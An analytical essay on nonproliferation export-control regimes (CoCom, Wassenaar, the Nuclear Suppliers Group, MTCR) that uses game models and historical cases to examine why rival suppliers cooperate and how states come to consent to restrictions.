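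CoCom's members had no replacement ready, so each government went on applying the old controls at its own discretion. Some called this interval "NoCom". In July 1996, 33 states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It adopted CoCom's practice of agreeing on common lists.

*COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (Cupitt and Grillot 1997) compares how closely CoCom's members cooperated in 1985–89 and 1990–94, using six categories of cooperative behaviour. Cooperation rose in every category after 1989, just as the Soviet threat was disappearing. Cupitt and Grillot attribute this to the members' sense of belonging to a community of liberal states. The finding counts against the idea that suppliers stop cooperating once their common enemy has gone. But closer cooperation need not mean stricter controls. Governments can also work together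 closely to relax an embargo, and CoCom did drop items from its lists in these years.

In *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, Lipson (1999) tries to explain why states created a successor to CoCom. If states cooperate only against a shared threat, they should have let CoCom end without replacing it. Access to Western technology gave former targets a reason to join a new regime, but it does not explain the form the regime took. Lipson gives more weight than most analysts to norms, arguing that governments had come to see export controls as part of being a responsible state. But Lipson also reports that alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes had persuaded governments that they still needed common controls, which suggests that a shared threat may have mattered too.

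When CoCom's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, they kept the control lists but gave up the veto over each other's exports. Under Wassenaar's founding rules, a government that licenses a sale another member has refused in the past three years must report this within 60 days of granting the licence, so other members may not learn of the sale until the goods have left. Only half the members supplied data on dual-use exports for the first exchange in September 1996, though participation improved the following spring.

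CoCom was an embargo on a named group of countries, enforced by mutual veto, and it ended in 1994. The reuse of its list should not count as survival, because by that standard hardly any regime would ever count as dead. The practice of coordinating export lists outlived CoCom and is now 77 years old. At its December 2025 plenary, the Wassenaar Arrangement updated its guidance for companies and reviewed pending membership applications.

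### What growth proves

The following totals come from the entry dates in the NSG's own history, published by the IAEA, and in the MTCR's list of partners. They count East Germany until unification and Czechoslovakia as one state until 1993.

| Date | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7 | – |
| January 1978 | 15 | – |
| End of 1987 | 24 | 7 |
| End of 1991 | 27 | 18 |
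| End of 1996 | 34 | 28 |
| End of 2000 | 39 | 32 |
| End of 2004 | 44 | 34 |
| End of 2013 | 48 | 34 |
| End of 2016 | 48 | 35 |
| 2026 | 48 | 35 |

The MTCR's *Joint statement agreed by consensus during the reinforced points of contact 2017* (2017), issued for its thirtieth anniversary, mentions the regime's growth from 7 to 35 members and its proven effectiveness in a single sentence. The growth is easy to verify, but it is not evidence that the regime is effective. The NSG added members throughout the years when it did not meet and Pakistan was buying what it needed for its centrifuges.

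A membership total also gives every member equal weight. China and Malta joined the NSG on the same day in May 2004, though China builds and exports reactors and Malta has no nuclear industry. As a matter of policy, the group took in every member of the European Union, including a few that an official quoted by Hibbs called "not real nuclear suppliers". Its criteria allow this because a state can qualify if listed goods merely pass through its territory. Admitting transit states has some use, since smugglers use their ports, but it limits supply much less than admitting a country that makes the goods.

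Growth also makes agreement harder to reach, because every new member can block a decision and there are now 48 governments rather than seven. Hibbs names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations, as persistent critics of the larger suppliers' plans for India. Those three would say, with some justification, that they were defending the rules.

New members matter most when they could otherwise have sold to buyers the existing members had refused. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea emerged as nuclear suppliers outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1980s, and Strulak considered it crucial to bring such states in. All four joined between 1994 and 2004. Membership commits them to the same guidelines and includes them in the system of refusal notices, though it doesn't guarantee that they refuse the right sales.

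The membership totals leave out states that promise to follow the rules without joining. Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have told the IAEA in writing that they will follow the NSG's guidelines, but nobody in the group checks whether they do. Israel, India and Pakistan are the nuclear-armed states that the full-scope safeguards condition originally shut out.

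Neither regime has admitted a new member since 2016, though both have applicants. NSG members have been considering India's admission since 2011, and nine EU countries are still waiting to join the MTCR.

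## Why rival suppliers agree to withhold technology

Refusing a sale achieves little if another country makes it, so it is surprising that competing suppliers agreed to hold back, and more surprising that the United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a better case for explaining this than the missile regime, which began among seven allies.

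### A small supplier game

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Two countries, A and B, can each build a reprocessing plant, and a third country that may want a bomb would like to buy one. The numbers are arbitrary. A supplier that sells alone gains 3. If both sell, they split the business and gain 1.5 each. Any sale also makes the world more dangerous, which costs each supplier 2, whoever made the sale. The payoffs, with A's first, are then:

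| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A sells | 1, −2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If A expects B to withhold, A gets 0 by withholding and 1 by selling, so it sells. If A expects B to sell, A loses 2 by withholding and only 0.5 by selling, so it still sells. B reasons the same way, so both sell and each ends up with −0.5, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

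The suppliers can do better if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each withholds for as long as the other does, and sells in every later round once the other has sold. A supplier that breaks the agreement gains 1 now and loses 0.5 in each round afterwards. If it gives the next round's payoff a weight of *w* relative to this round's, the later losses are worth 0.5 × *w*/(1 − *w*) today. They exceed the gain of 1 when *w* is above two thirds, and the supplier then does better to withhold. At a weight of one half, the later losses are worth only 0.5 and the supplier sells. A government might well be that impatient if its reactor builder needs orders this year, or if it doubts that the agreement will last.

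All this assumes that B notices the sale. If B finds out one round late, A can sell twice before B retaliates, and the weight needed to sustain withholding rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. This is part of the case for the NSG's refusal notices.

If an outsider sells regardless of what A and B do, each of them ends up at −2 even if both withhold. If they both sell too, and the three sellers split the 3, each gets −1. Selling is now better for A and B jointly as well as separately, so no promise or threat between them can make withholding worthwhile. This conclusion is a little too bleak, because it assumes that the outsider's plant is as good as theirs. A buyer that can get only a worse or later plant still loses something when the best suppliers refuse.

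The game also assumes that both suppliers fear the sale equally. A supplier that values the harm to its security at 1 instead of 2 would be better off if both sold (1.5 − 1 = 0.5) than if both withheld. It would therefore agree to withhold only if someone paid or threatened it.

### Great powers that police the market

In her 2019 article *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", great powers that try to stop the bomb from spreading. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another for a lower price, a better plant and looser inspections.

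India played rival suppliers against each other in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the Americans were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. India also told Britain enough about its talks with France to get a better British offer. Romania bargained in a similar way, and in the late 1960s Canada put together a package for it so generous that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" A Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology of American origin eventually yielded the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

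Great powers can end this bidding by organising the suppliers into what Gheorghe calls a cartel. Its members mostly stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sell reactors only to buyers who accept inspections. On this theory, whether the great powers succeed depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete. A single dominant power can put pressure on every supplier. Two can each discipline their own allies if relations between them are tolerable. With three or more, agreement is harder to reach, and each is tempted to leave the others to restrain suppliers. The table compares the theory's five predictions with the historical record.

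| Great powers | Rivalry | Predicted policing | Predicted spread of weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | No such period in the data |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74: seven new nuclear states |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | No such period in the data |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90: two new nuclear states |
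| One | None | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014: North Korea armed, South Africa disarmed |

Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from twenty archives. Before 1975, suppliers sold enrichment and reprocessing plants largely without restriction. Sales of these plants then collapsed, and most of the remaining nuclear trade was in reactors under safeguards. The number of countries seeking a bomb, or the ability to build one at short notice, also fell, and by Gheorghe's count only Saudi Arabia was still trying in 2014.

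The record fits the theory, but the evidence on weapons comes from ten countries, so small changes in the counting matter a lot. The seven early cases include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe does not list among the countries the market helped. They also include India, which she counts from its 1974 test, though some scholars date its arsenal later because India described that test as a peaceful explosion. If India became a nuclear power in the late 1980s, there were six new nuclear states in the 30 years to 1974 and three in the next 16, which is almost the same rate.

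Even a much firmer correlation wouldn't show why proliferation slowed. Other possible causes include the NPT, which came into force in 1970, the US aid cutoffs over enrichment and reprocessing sales, which Congress began in 1976, and the end of the Cold War, which removed some countries' reasons for wanting a bomb. In these totals, a country that gives up because nobody will sell to it looks the same as one that has lost interest. Gheorghe takes the buyers' motives as given and concedes that the broad trends reveal little about causes, so she adds case studies of India, South Korea and Romania.

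Gheorghe's market data are also incomplete because they count sales of whole plants but not parts, such as the inverters that Pakistan sought for its centrifuges. The trade in plants could therefore stop while a weapons programme continued. She calls the early NSG "highly effective", which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's account of the same years. She also says that the members banned enrichment and reprocessing sales in the 1990s, while Stewart finds that they could agree only to keep "exercising restraint".

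Gheorghe's treatment of rivalry is also open to doubt. She classes the whole of 1975–90 as mild, although it includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the war scares of the early 1980s. Washington and Moscow kept cooperating on nuclear exports through those years, and they had negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, in what she classes as the intense period. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, even when the two were bitter enemies. Their cooperation, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled as collusion, seems to have depended less on the general state of relations than the theory requires.

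### The bargaining of 1974 to 1977

Stewart, building on the historian Isabelle Anstey's work, describes an earlier attempt at cooperation, a Western Suppliers Group that met in the 1960s to coordinate safeguards. It produced no common controls, and France insisted on deciding case by case.

In March 1974, two months before India's test, an American government committee warned that other suppliers might ignore the Zangger Committee's rules if they seriously expected France to undercut them. William Burr quotes the warning in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection he edited for the National Security Archive. So the test added urgency to a problem that officials had already identified.

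Kissinger, then secretary of state, had earlier been dismissive of the NPT. At a staff meeting in August 1974, he said he was reluctant to have the United States charging around the world "like Don Quixote". He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so other countries should share the work of preventing proliferation. But he agreed to approach Moscow and Paris, and chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference.

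Moscow was easy to persuade. The Americans sent their proposals in October, and by December the Soviets had agreed to attend. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, so it lost few sales through restraint, and as a co-sponsor of the NPT it had already been careful about what it supplied. American officials worried mainly that Moscow would dislike being the only communist government taking part, so they presented the first seven members as the core of a larger group that could include Soviet allies.

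West Germany would take part only if all the key suppliers did, which in practice meant France. Both countries had a lot to lose. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that between the late 1960s and the late 1970s the French share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 percent, and the West German share from 7.5 to 20 percent. Neither had enough orders at home. In July 1974 the United States stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers. Its allies concluded they couldn't rely on American fuel, which gave them another reason to develop enrichment and reprocessing themselves and sell the technology abroad.

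French diplomats feared being part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or being outvoted inside it. In April 1975 Kissinger promised them in writing that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. A week later the seven suppliers met in London. The promises persuaded France to take part, and the consensus rule gave it a veto. By September, according to Stewart, British officials believed that four of the seven favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. Kissinger would not press Paris, so the group adopted guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards.

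The United States also made concessions to secure French cooperation. The American company Control Data wanted to sell France an advanced computer for its nuclear weapons programme, which a 1964 presidential directive forbade. The government had turned down similar requests before, but in May 1976 Kissinger advised President Ford to make an exception, arguing that it could help win French agreement on reprocessing exports. American officials also agreed to ease restrictions on French reactor sales to the Soviet Union. The United States was therefore prepared to help one country improve its nuclear weapons in return for help in denying them to others. Such concessions were an effective way to secure a supplier's restraint, but they are hard to justify by any principle that a country buying nuclear technology would accept.

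#### South Korea and Pakistan

South Korea began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons after 1969, when President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It sought a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States got France to agree to withdraw if it received compensation, and threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. South Korea gave way in January 1976.

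Gheorghe presents this as a success for the cartel. But the group adopted its guidelines only that month, and they did not apply to existing contracts. The outcome probably owed more to American power over South Korea, an ally that depended on American troops and credit. French cooperation still mattered, because South Korea had no obvious alternative supplier once France withdrew.

France often cooperated by not objecting. According to Sarkar, President Giscard d'Estaing preferred the buyer to cancel, because his government would then owe French industry no compensation and would not appear to be taking orders from Washington. Giscard wanted to limit nuclear exports, but his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and France's atomic energy commission did not.

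Pakistan signed a contract for a French reprocessing plant in 1974. Kissinger visited both countries in August 1976 to stop the deal, but Pakistan would not cancel, and Chirac rejected the American pressure in the name of French sovereignty. Chirac left office later that month. Giscard then set up a council to supervise nuclear exports, and in December France announced that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants. In Stewart's account, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would not complete the existing deal. By then Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment.

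#### Brazil

In June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil at least eight reactors and the plants for a complete fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil had a military government and had not signed the NPT. The deal was worth 10 to 12 billion marks, West Germany's largest export order to that date. American objections helped secure an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but West Germany refused to cancel the sale. In June 1977, six months after France, it announced its own moratorium on reprocessing exports, which ended a planned sale to Iran but exempted Brazil.

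Sarkar explains the difference between France and West Germany partly by what Washington could offer. France wanted computers and military cooperation, but West Germany wanted much less from the United States. The French state also largely controlled its nuclear industry, which made a promise from the president credible. In West Germany, an economics ministry that favoured exports controlled export licences, and several firms were competing for business. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt treated reactors much like any other export.

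A smaller case closely resembles the game. After India's test, Canada and the United States refused to license compressors that Allis-Chalmers wanted to sell to an Indian heavy-water plant. Borsig, a West Berlin company that made the same type under licence from Allis-Chalmers, took the order, and Bonn approved it in July 1975. The United States then pressed Bonn to stop the shipment. It had extra leverage because the Western Allies still had to authorise exports from West Berlin, but it was reluctant to be seen damaging the city's economy. In 1976 Bonn told Borsig that it would not get the export licence after all, and early in 1977 it decided to put such compressors on its control list. Yet in January 1975 Kissinger had approved an American company's sale of parts for another Indian heavy-water plant, without safeguards.

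Sarkar calls the result a partial success, which seems right because the United States did more to change what France and West Germany would sell in future than to undo their past sales. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, also finds a mixed record, and blames it partly on Washington's failure to put non-proliferation consistently ahead of its other interests.

These histories support Gheorghe's claim that suppliers needed a great power to organise them, but give less support to the idea that great powers want restraint and lesser powers resist it. In *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), Nicholas Miller's review of Burr's work points out that Britain and Canada wanted stricter controls than the United States did. Miller also notes that the United States could have organised suppliers in the 1950s, when it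 dominated the market, but did so only after India's test, when its lead was shrinking.

### Can three rivals do what two did?

Gheorghe dates the end of American dominance to about 2014. If the United States, China and Russia now compete intensely, the theory's worst case applies, in which the group is too divided to police the market and proliferation rises sharply. In 2019 she pointed to the quarrel over admitting India and Pakistan to the NSG, and to China's nuclear sales to Pakistan. Saudi Arabia wanted reactors and enrichment technology, and could turn to China if American or Russian conditions were too strict. Fear of losing the sale might lead the United States and Russia to relax those conditions.

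No other country has openly acquired nuclear weapons since she wrote. That is weak evidence against the forecast, because a weapons programme can easily take more than a decade. But it means that no clear case yet supports the theory's predictions for a world of several great powers.

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, written after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, argues for reviving cooperation. According to the brief, Russia and China once helped to negotiate with Iran and sanction North Korea, but now obstruct such efforts. Russia has come to rely on Iran and North Korea for arms in its war against Ukraine, and China buys large amounts of Iranian oil. The United States gave Russia and China further reasons for distrust when it abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and later bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

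The brief argues that the United States, Russia and China all still have a selfish interest in cooperating, since uncontrolled proliferation would threaten their dominance. Russia and China would also face the risk that American allies near their borders would build nuclear weapons. This argument is serious, but it applies to some buyers much more than others. In the 1970s the disputed sales were mostly to countries such as South Korea, Pakistan, Brazil and the Shah's Iran. None was a Soviet ally, so Moscow gave up little by helping to refuse them. Today Washington worries most about North Korea and Iran, which are useful to Moscow and Beijing. In the terms of the game, the three suppliers no longer expect the same harm to their security from the same sale. Russia and China could sincerely want to keep nuclear weapons from South Korea and still see little reason to pressure Iran.

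The Quincy Institute recommended extending New START for a year, reviving crisis hotlines and opening three-way talks to cap nuclear arsenals. New START has since expired. None of these proposals deals with exports, although smaller arsenals might make an export agreement easier to reach.

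## How much consent a supplier regime needs

How much consent a regime needs depends mostly on whether it is trying to stop a sale or to stop the buyer from building the item. Suppliers can do the first by agreeing among themselves, without asking the buyer, but they can't do the second that way.

### Withholding and prohibiting

An agreement to withhold exports limits what suppliers sell, so it needs the consent of every country that could fill the order, but not the buyer's. When West Germany refused Borsig a licence for the compressors that India wanted, India's opinion made no difference. The refusal worked because Borsig had to obey West German law, and because Canada and the United States had already turned India down.

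A prohibition limits what other states may build for themselves, including in factories that no supplier controls, so somebody has to persuade or force the government concerned to stop. The NPT relies on acceptance, so it doesn't bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which haven't joined it. Israel has used force. In 1981 its aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, which had accepted the prohibition by joining the NPT. Neither the treaty nor the air strike stopped Iraq from seeking nuclear weapons. After the strike, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with seven thousand employees. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) reports that it stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade.

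The NSG and the MTCR only withhold exports, but withholding them can help bring about a prohibition. Under the full-scope condition, a state that wants to import a reactor must open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, which is much of what it would have to do as an NPT party. And as long as a buyer needs something it cannot make, suppliers' refusal to provide it has the effect of a prohibition.

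Suppliers may also come to need the consent of buyers whose consent they don't need now. Argentina, Brazil and South Korea, for example, bought nuclear technology before they became suppliers themselves and the NSG had to bring them in.

### Free, purchased and pressured consent

A government consents freely if it would accept a restriction without any reward or threat aimed at it. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco came close to free consent. They ratified the NPT quickly and, according to Verdier, would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered.

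Free consent can still depend on what other countries do. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily", but had no desire to, though this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Kaplow (2014) argues that the more a state's benefit from complying depends on others complying, the more a regime's track record influences its decision. That record now looks poor to many non-nuclear states. The think tank BASIC argues that the NPT's bargain has become harder to sustain because the nuclear powers keep modernising their arsenals while non-proliferation pressure stays concentrated on a few countries. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses half a year after their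 failed conference.

Some states consent in exchange for specific benefits. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and they joined the NPT as non-nuclear states after American mediation and financial help. Such consent may not last once the benefits stop. Verdier argues that North Korea, Iraq and Iran accelerated their nuclear programmes because Soviet security guarantees lost credibility in the late 1980s and Russia withdrew them in 1991. This is plausible for North Korea, but Iran had no Soviet guarantee.

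A state gives pressured consent in response to a threat. South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant under American pressure, but also partly in return for a promise that American troops would stay in the country. Most of the difficult cases combine threats and inducements in this way.

Pressure also played a part at the 1995 conference where the NPT's parties made the treaty permanent and endorsed the NSG's full-scope condition. In H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), Miller argues that Gibbons's book on the American role in the non-proliferation regime underplays American coercion, especially at that conference. The pressure was mainly about extending the treaty, but it makes the endorsement weaker evidence that buyers accepted the suppliers' rules willingly.

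A government that gives in to pressure has still accepted the restriction, and may keep to it for decades. But its acceptance is poor evidence that the restriction is fair, and the government has a reason to look for a way out once the pressure eases.

### Verdier's model

Verdier's article models which states join the NPT and on what terms. The treaty's sponsors are the nuclear powers, mainly the United States and the Soviet Union. Every other state has one local rival, as Brazil had Argentina. Four quantities decide whether it joins:

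- *z* is the value of keeping the weapons option, meaning what a state gains by being armed when its rival is not, and loses when only the rival is armed;
- *c* is the cost of building weapons;
- *d* is the penalty that the sponsors impose for staying out;
- *a* is the payment they offer for joining, such as technology, aid or protection.

If the rival stays unarmed, a state gets *a* by joining and *z* − *c* − *d* by refusing and building. If the rival builds, the state gets *a* − *z* by joining and −*c* − *d* by refusing, because two arsenals cancel each other out. In both situations it joins if

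*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

The NSG raises *d*, because a state outside the treaty loses access to nuclear trade. It arguably also raises *c*, because a state that can't buy parts must pay more to make or smuggle them. A one-unit rise in either reduces the necessary payment by one unit.

Suppose that building costs 1 and the penalty is 2. Each member is worth 5 to the sponsors, and punishing an outsider costs them 1. Leave aside the costs of inspecting, negotiating and making threats. Three states differ only in how much they value the weapons option:

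| State | *z* | Payment needed | Sponsors' gain if it joins | Sponsors' gain if it stays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 0 | 5 | −1 | Joins on the treaty alone |
| Worried | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Joins with a side deal |
| Threatened | 10 | 7 | −2 | −1 | Sponsors leave it out and punish it |

The formula gives −1 for the safe state, so that state needs no payment. The threatened state would join for a payment of 7, but the sponsors lose less by punishing it than by paying it.

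The sponsors end up with 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. If they had to offer every state the same terms, they would get at most 3, because any incentive large enough to win over the worried state would also go to the safe one, which would have joined without it. Verdier uses this waste to explain why the superpowers put some incentives in a general treaty and others, such as defence guarantees, in separate agreements. They still wanted a treaty because one negotiation takes less effort than a hundred.

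A harsher penalty brings in more members, but more of their consent is given under pressure. If the sponsors double the penalty to 4, and the cost of punishing an outsider also doubles, to 2, the payments fall to 0, 1 and 5. The sponsors now break even on the threatened state if it joins and lose 2 if it doesn't, so they include it, and all three states become members. But the worried state gets 1 for a promise that used to earn it 3, and the threatened state accepts a payment it would have refused under the lower penalty.

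With no penalty, the three states would ask for 1, 5 and 9. So even the safe state, which seems to join freely, joins partly because of the penalty. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. If this is because the United States can no longer punish outsiders as severely, the sponsors will have to offer more or accept more outsiders.

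Verdier's full model also includes cheating. Suppose a member that secretly builds weapons has an even chance of escaping detection. To deter the worried state from cheating, the sponsors must threaten a penalty of 7 when *d* is 2 and 9 when *d* is 4. The penalty is larger in the second case because the state receives a smaller payment and so has less to lose if inspectors catch it. The threatened state, which joins only under the harsher terms, would need a threat of 13. States that join under pressure therefore need closer inspection, stronger threats or both.

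The model assumes that everyone knows every state's *z*. But governments have a reason to exaggerate it, since a state that seems to want the bomb badly gets a better offer. Verdier also counts defence guarantees as inducements to join, although NATO's guarantee is almost twenty years older than the NPT. It is at least as natural to say that NATO reduced the value of the weapons option for its members. The formula treats the two cases alike, but a country that no longer wants the bomb consents more freely than one that gives it up in return for an inducement.

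### Did states join as the model predicts?

Verdier tested parts of the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. The method takes the countries still outside the treaty each year and estimates which characteristics made them quicker or slower to ratify. The preferred version covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified.

| Characteristic | Rate of joining |
|---|---|
| In a long-running military rivalry | 41% lower |
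| Superpower defence guarantee, outside the Rio Pact | 71% higher |
| Income per person higher by one standard deviation | 35% lower |
| Population higher by one standard deviation | 23% lower |
| American aid per person higher by one standard deviation | 4% higher |

These results fit the model. Rivalry raises *z*, and a guarantee works as a payment. Richer and larger countries can afford weapons more easily, so their *c* is lower. Verdier found no sign that countries were conforming to a spreading norm, since they did not join faster as the number of members grew.

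But the results on security depend on how the test treats Latin America. In the first version, neither hostile neighbours nor defence guarantees had a statistically significant effect. They became significant once Verdier accounted separately for the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas, whose members were slow to ratify. Verdier has no ready explanation for this exception. Latin American states may have seen less need for a second treaty because they had negotiated their own nuclear-free zone in 1967.

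Between 1977 and 1991, when the NSG did not meet, countries joined the NPT at about half the rate of the years before and after. Verdier attributes this to the breakdown of the suppliers' cartel and to weak inspections, which made it easier to stay out of the treaty or cheat on it. The superpowers did not compensate with better side deals. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the United States went on giving Pakistan full military aid until 1990.

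The evidence for this explanation is rather thin. Members went on applying the NSG's guidelines in those years, so the penalty had weakened but not disappeared. The Cold War also ended just as the NSG revived, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all had new governments with their own reasons to change policy. A variable that only marks the years can't distinguish between these causes.

The slowdown doesn't clearly follow from the model either. If punishing outsiders becomes more expensive and sponsors are still determined to do it, they should try to have fewer outsiders. In the example above, raising the cost of punishing the threatened state from 1 to 3 would make it cheaper to pay that state 7 and let it in. Verdier gets the opposite prediction by supposing that sponsors let the penalty lapse without increasing the payments. That may well be what happened, but it is an assumption about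 how governments behaved.

The tests also measure only signatures, but consent requires states to keep complying after they sign. Verdier counts four NPT parties that began cheating between 1977 and 1991: Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

Verdier thought the nuclear powers could not meet India's terms for joining the treaty. India wanted them to disarm, and they could not do that and still protect the allies whose consent depended on their protection. A few months after the article came out in mid-2008, the NSG exempted India from full-scope safeguards, so India received a side deal without joining the treaty.

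### Coercing a few states

Verdier treats the sponsors as a single actor, which leaves out the problem of getting two enemies to act together. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman address this problem in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the NPT had to be both a cartel that the superpowers imposed and a grand bargain that other states accepted, whereas scholars had usually described it as one or the other. The superpowers had to collude to coerce some states, and this was practical only because most states complied voluntarily.

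Suppose, for illustration, that each superpower would lose 3 units if a new nuclear power emerged, and that stopping it would take 4 units of aid, threats and diplomatic attention. Neither would act alone, but if they shared the effort, each would give up 2 units to avoid losing 3. Collusion also prevents one superpower from befriending a state that the other is threatening. Stopping three holdouts would take 12 units in total, but stopping thirty would take 120, which is probably more than the two superpowers could supply.

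Most states comply because they would rather forgo nuclear weapons than have many nuclear-armed neighbours, but this works only if they expect the superpowers to stop the holdouts. Their voluntary compliance in turn keeps the number of holdouts small enough for the superpowers to coerce. If the superpowers stop policing the holdouts, some of the states that complied voluntarily will reconsider, and there will be more states to police.

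The number of holdouts has been small. *Durable institution under fire*, a paper on the NPT from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts more than 30 states that have explored nuclear weapons, but only four that have them today besides the five the treaty recognises. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

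Historians have been less sure. Of the four reviews of the paper and related work in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), Leopoldo Nuti's is the most critical. Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' collusion to the trouble that France and China had caused in their alliances after acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuti replies that the superpowers needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other, and that Moscow worried far more about West Germany than about China. He cites a document from Balazs Szalontai's work in which a Soviet diplomat says that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test.

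If Nuti is right, the superpowers coerced states when it suited their other aims and never had a policy of policing holdouts consistently. American behaviour towards Pakistan in the 1980s supports this view. It need not refute the theory, since two powers can collude over the countries they both fear and ignore the rest. But it means small states had less reason to rely on the superpowers.

Nuti also questions some of Coe and Vaynman's facts. Italy fought the NPT hard and gave up its resistance only in 1975, yet they class it as an early supporter that needed only some diplomatic attention. Italy is one country, but the theory depends on how many states complied willingly, and a reluctant state that eventually signs is easy to miscount as willing. The United States also used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow, although Coe and Vaynman claim that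 neither superpower interfered with nuclear matters in the other's bloc. Their model assumes that only superpowers can stop a determined state, which overlooks Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria.

Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how earlier superpower cooperation fits in, such as the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Julia Macdonald asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Recent events suggest that it often won't. The Greek news site Enikos reported that in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft in the UN Security Council that eleven members had voted for. The draft would have let independent experts keep monitoring sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme.

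### Resolution 1540

In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council to require export controls, and in 2004 the Council tried to extend them to every country at once. The United States negotiated a text with the other permanent members, which caused some consternation among everyone else, according to SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*. At the request of some members, the Council held an open debate on 22 April. RFE/RL reported that representatives of more than 50 states spoke and that some feared the Council was exceeding its authority. One speaker said, in the record published by the UN Security Council, "Those who are bound should be heard."

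The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all UN members. The resolution requires every state to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and goods in transit that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. It names neither the NSG nor the MTCR, but a footnote defines the items to control as those "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national lists. "Arrangements" most naturally refers to the supplier regimes, so their lists became a reference for well over a hundred governments that had no part in writing them.

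The obligation is loose. The Acronym Institute reads the resolution's first three paragraphs, including the one on export controls, as legally binding and the rest as political commitments. The later paragraph on control lists only recognises that they are useful and calls on states to develop them where necessary. But the required controls cover transfers to states as well as to private buyers, according to a legal briefing from Chatham House, although the resolution was aimed mainly at terrorists.

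Resolution 1540 requires all states to withhold nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups and to ban those groups from making or acquiring them. It doesn't prohibit any government from building these weapons, and it leaves the rights of NPT parties unchanged.

It is harder to say whether the constrained states consented. By joining the United Nations, they had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council passed this one unanimously, with Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan among those voting in favour (UN Security Council, 2004). In its explanation of its vote, published as *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Pakistan Mission to the UN), Pakistan insisted that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". But it supported the text because the sponsors had revised it three times to meet objections and assured other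 states that each would write its own laws.

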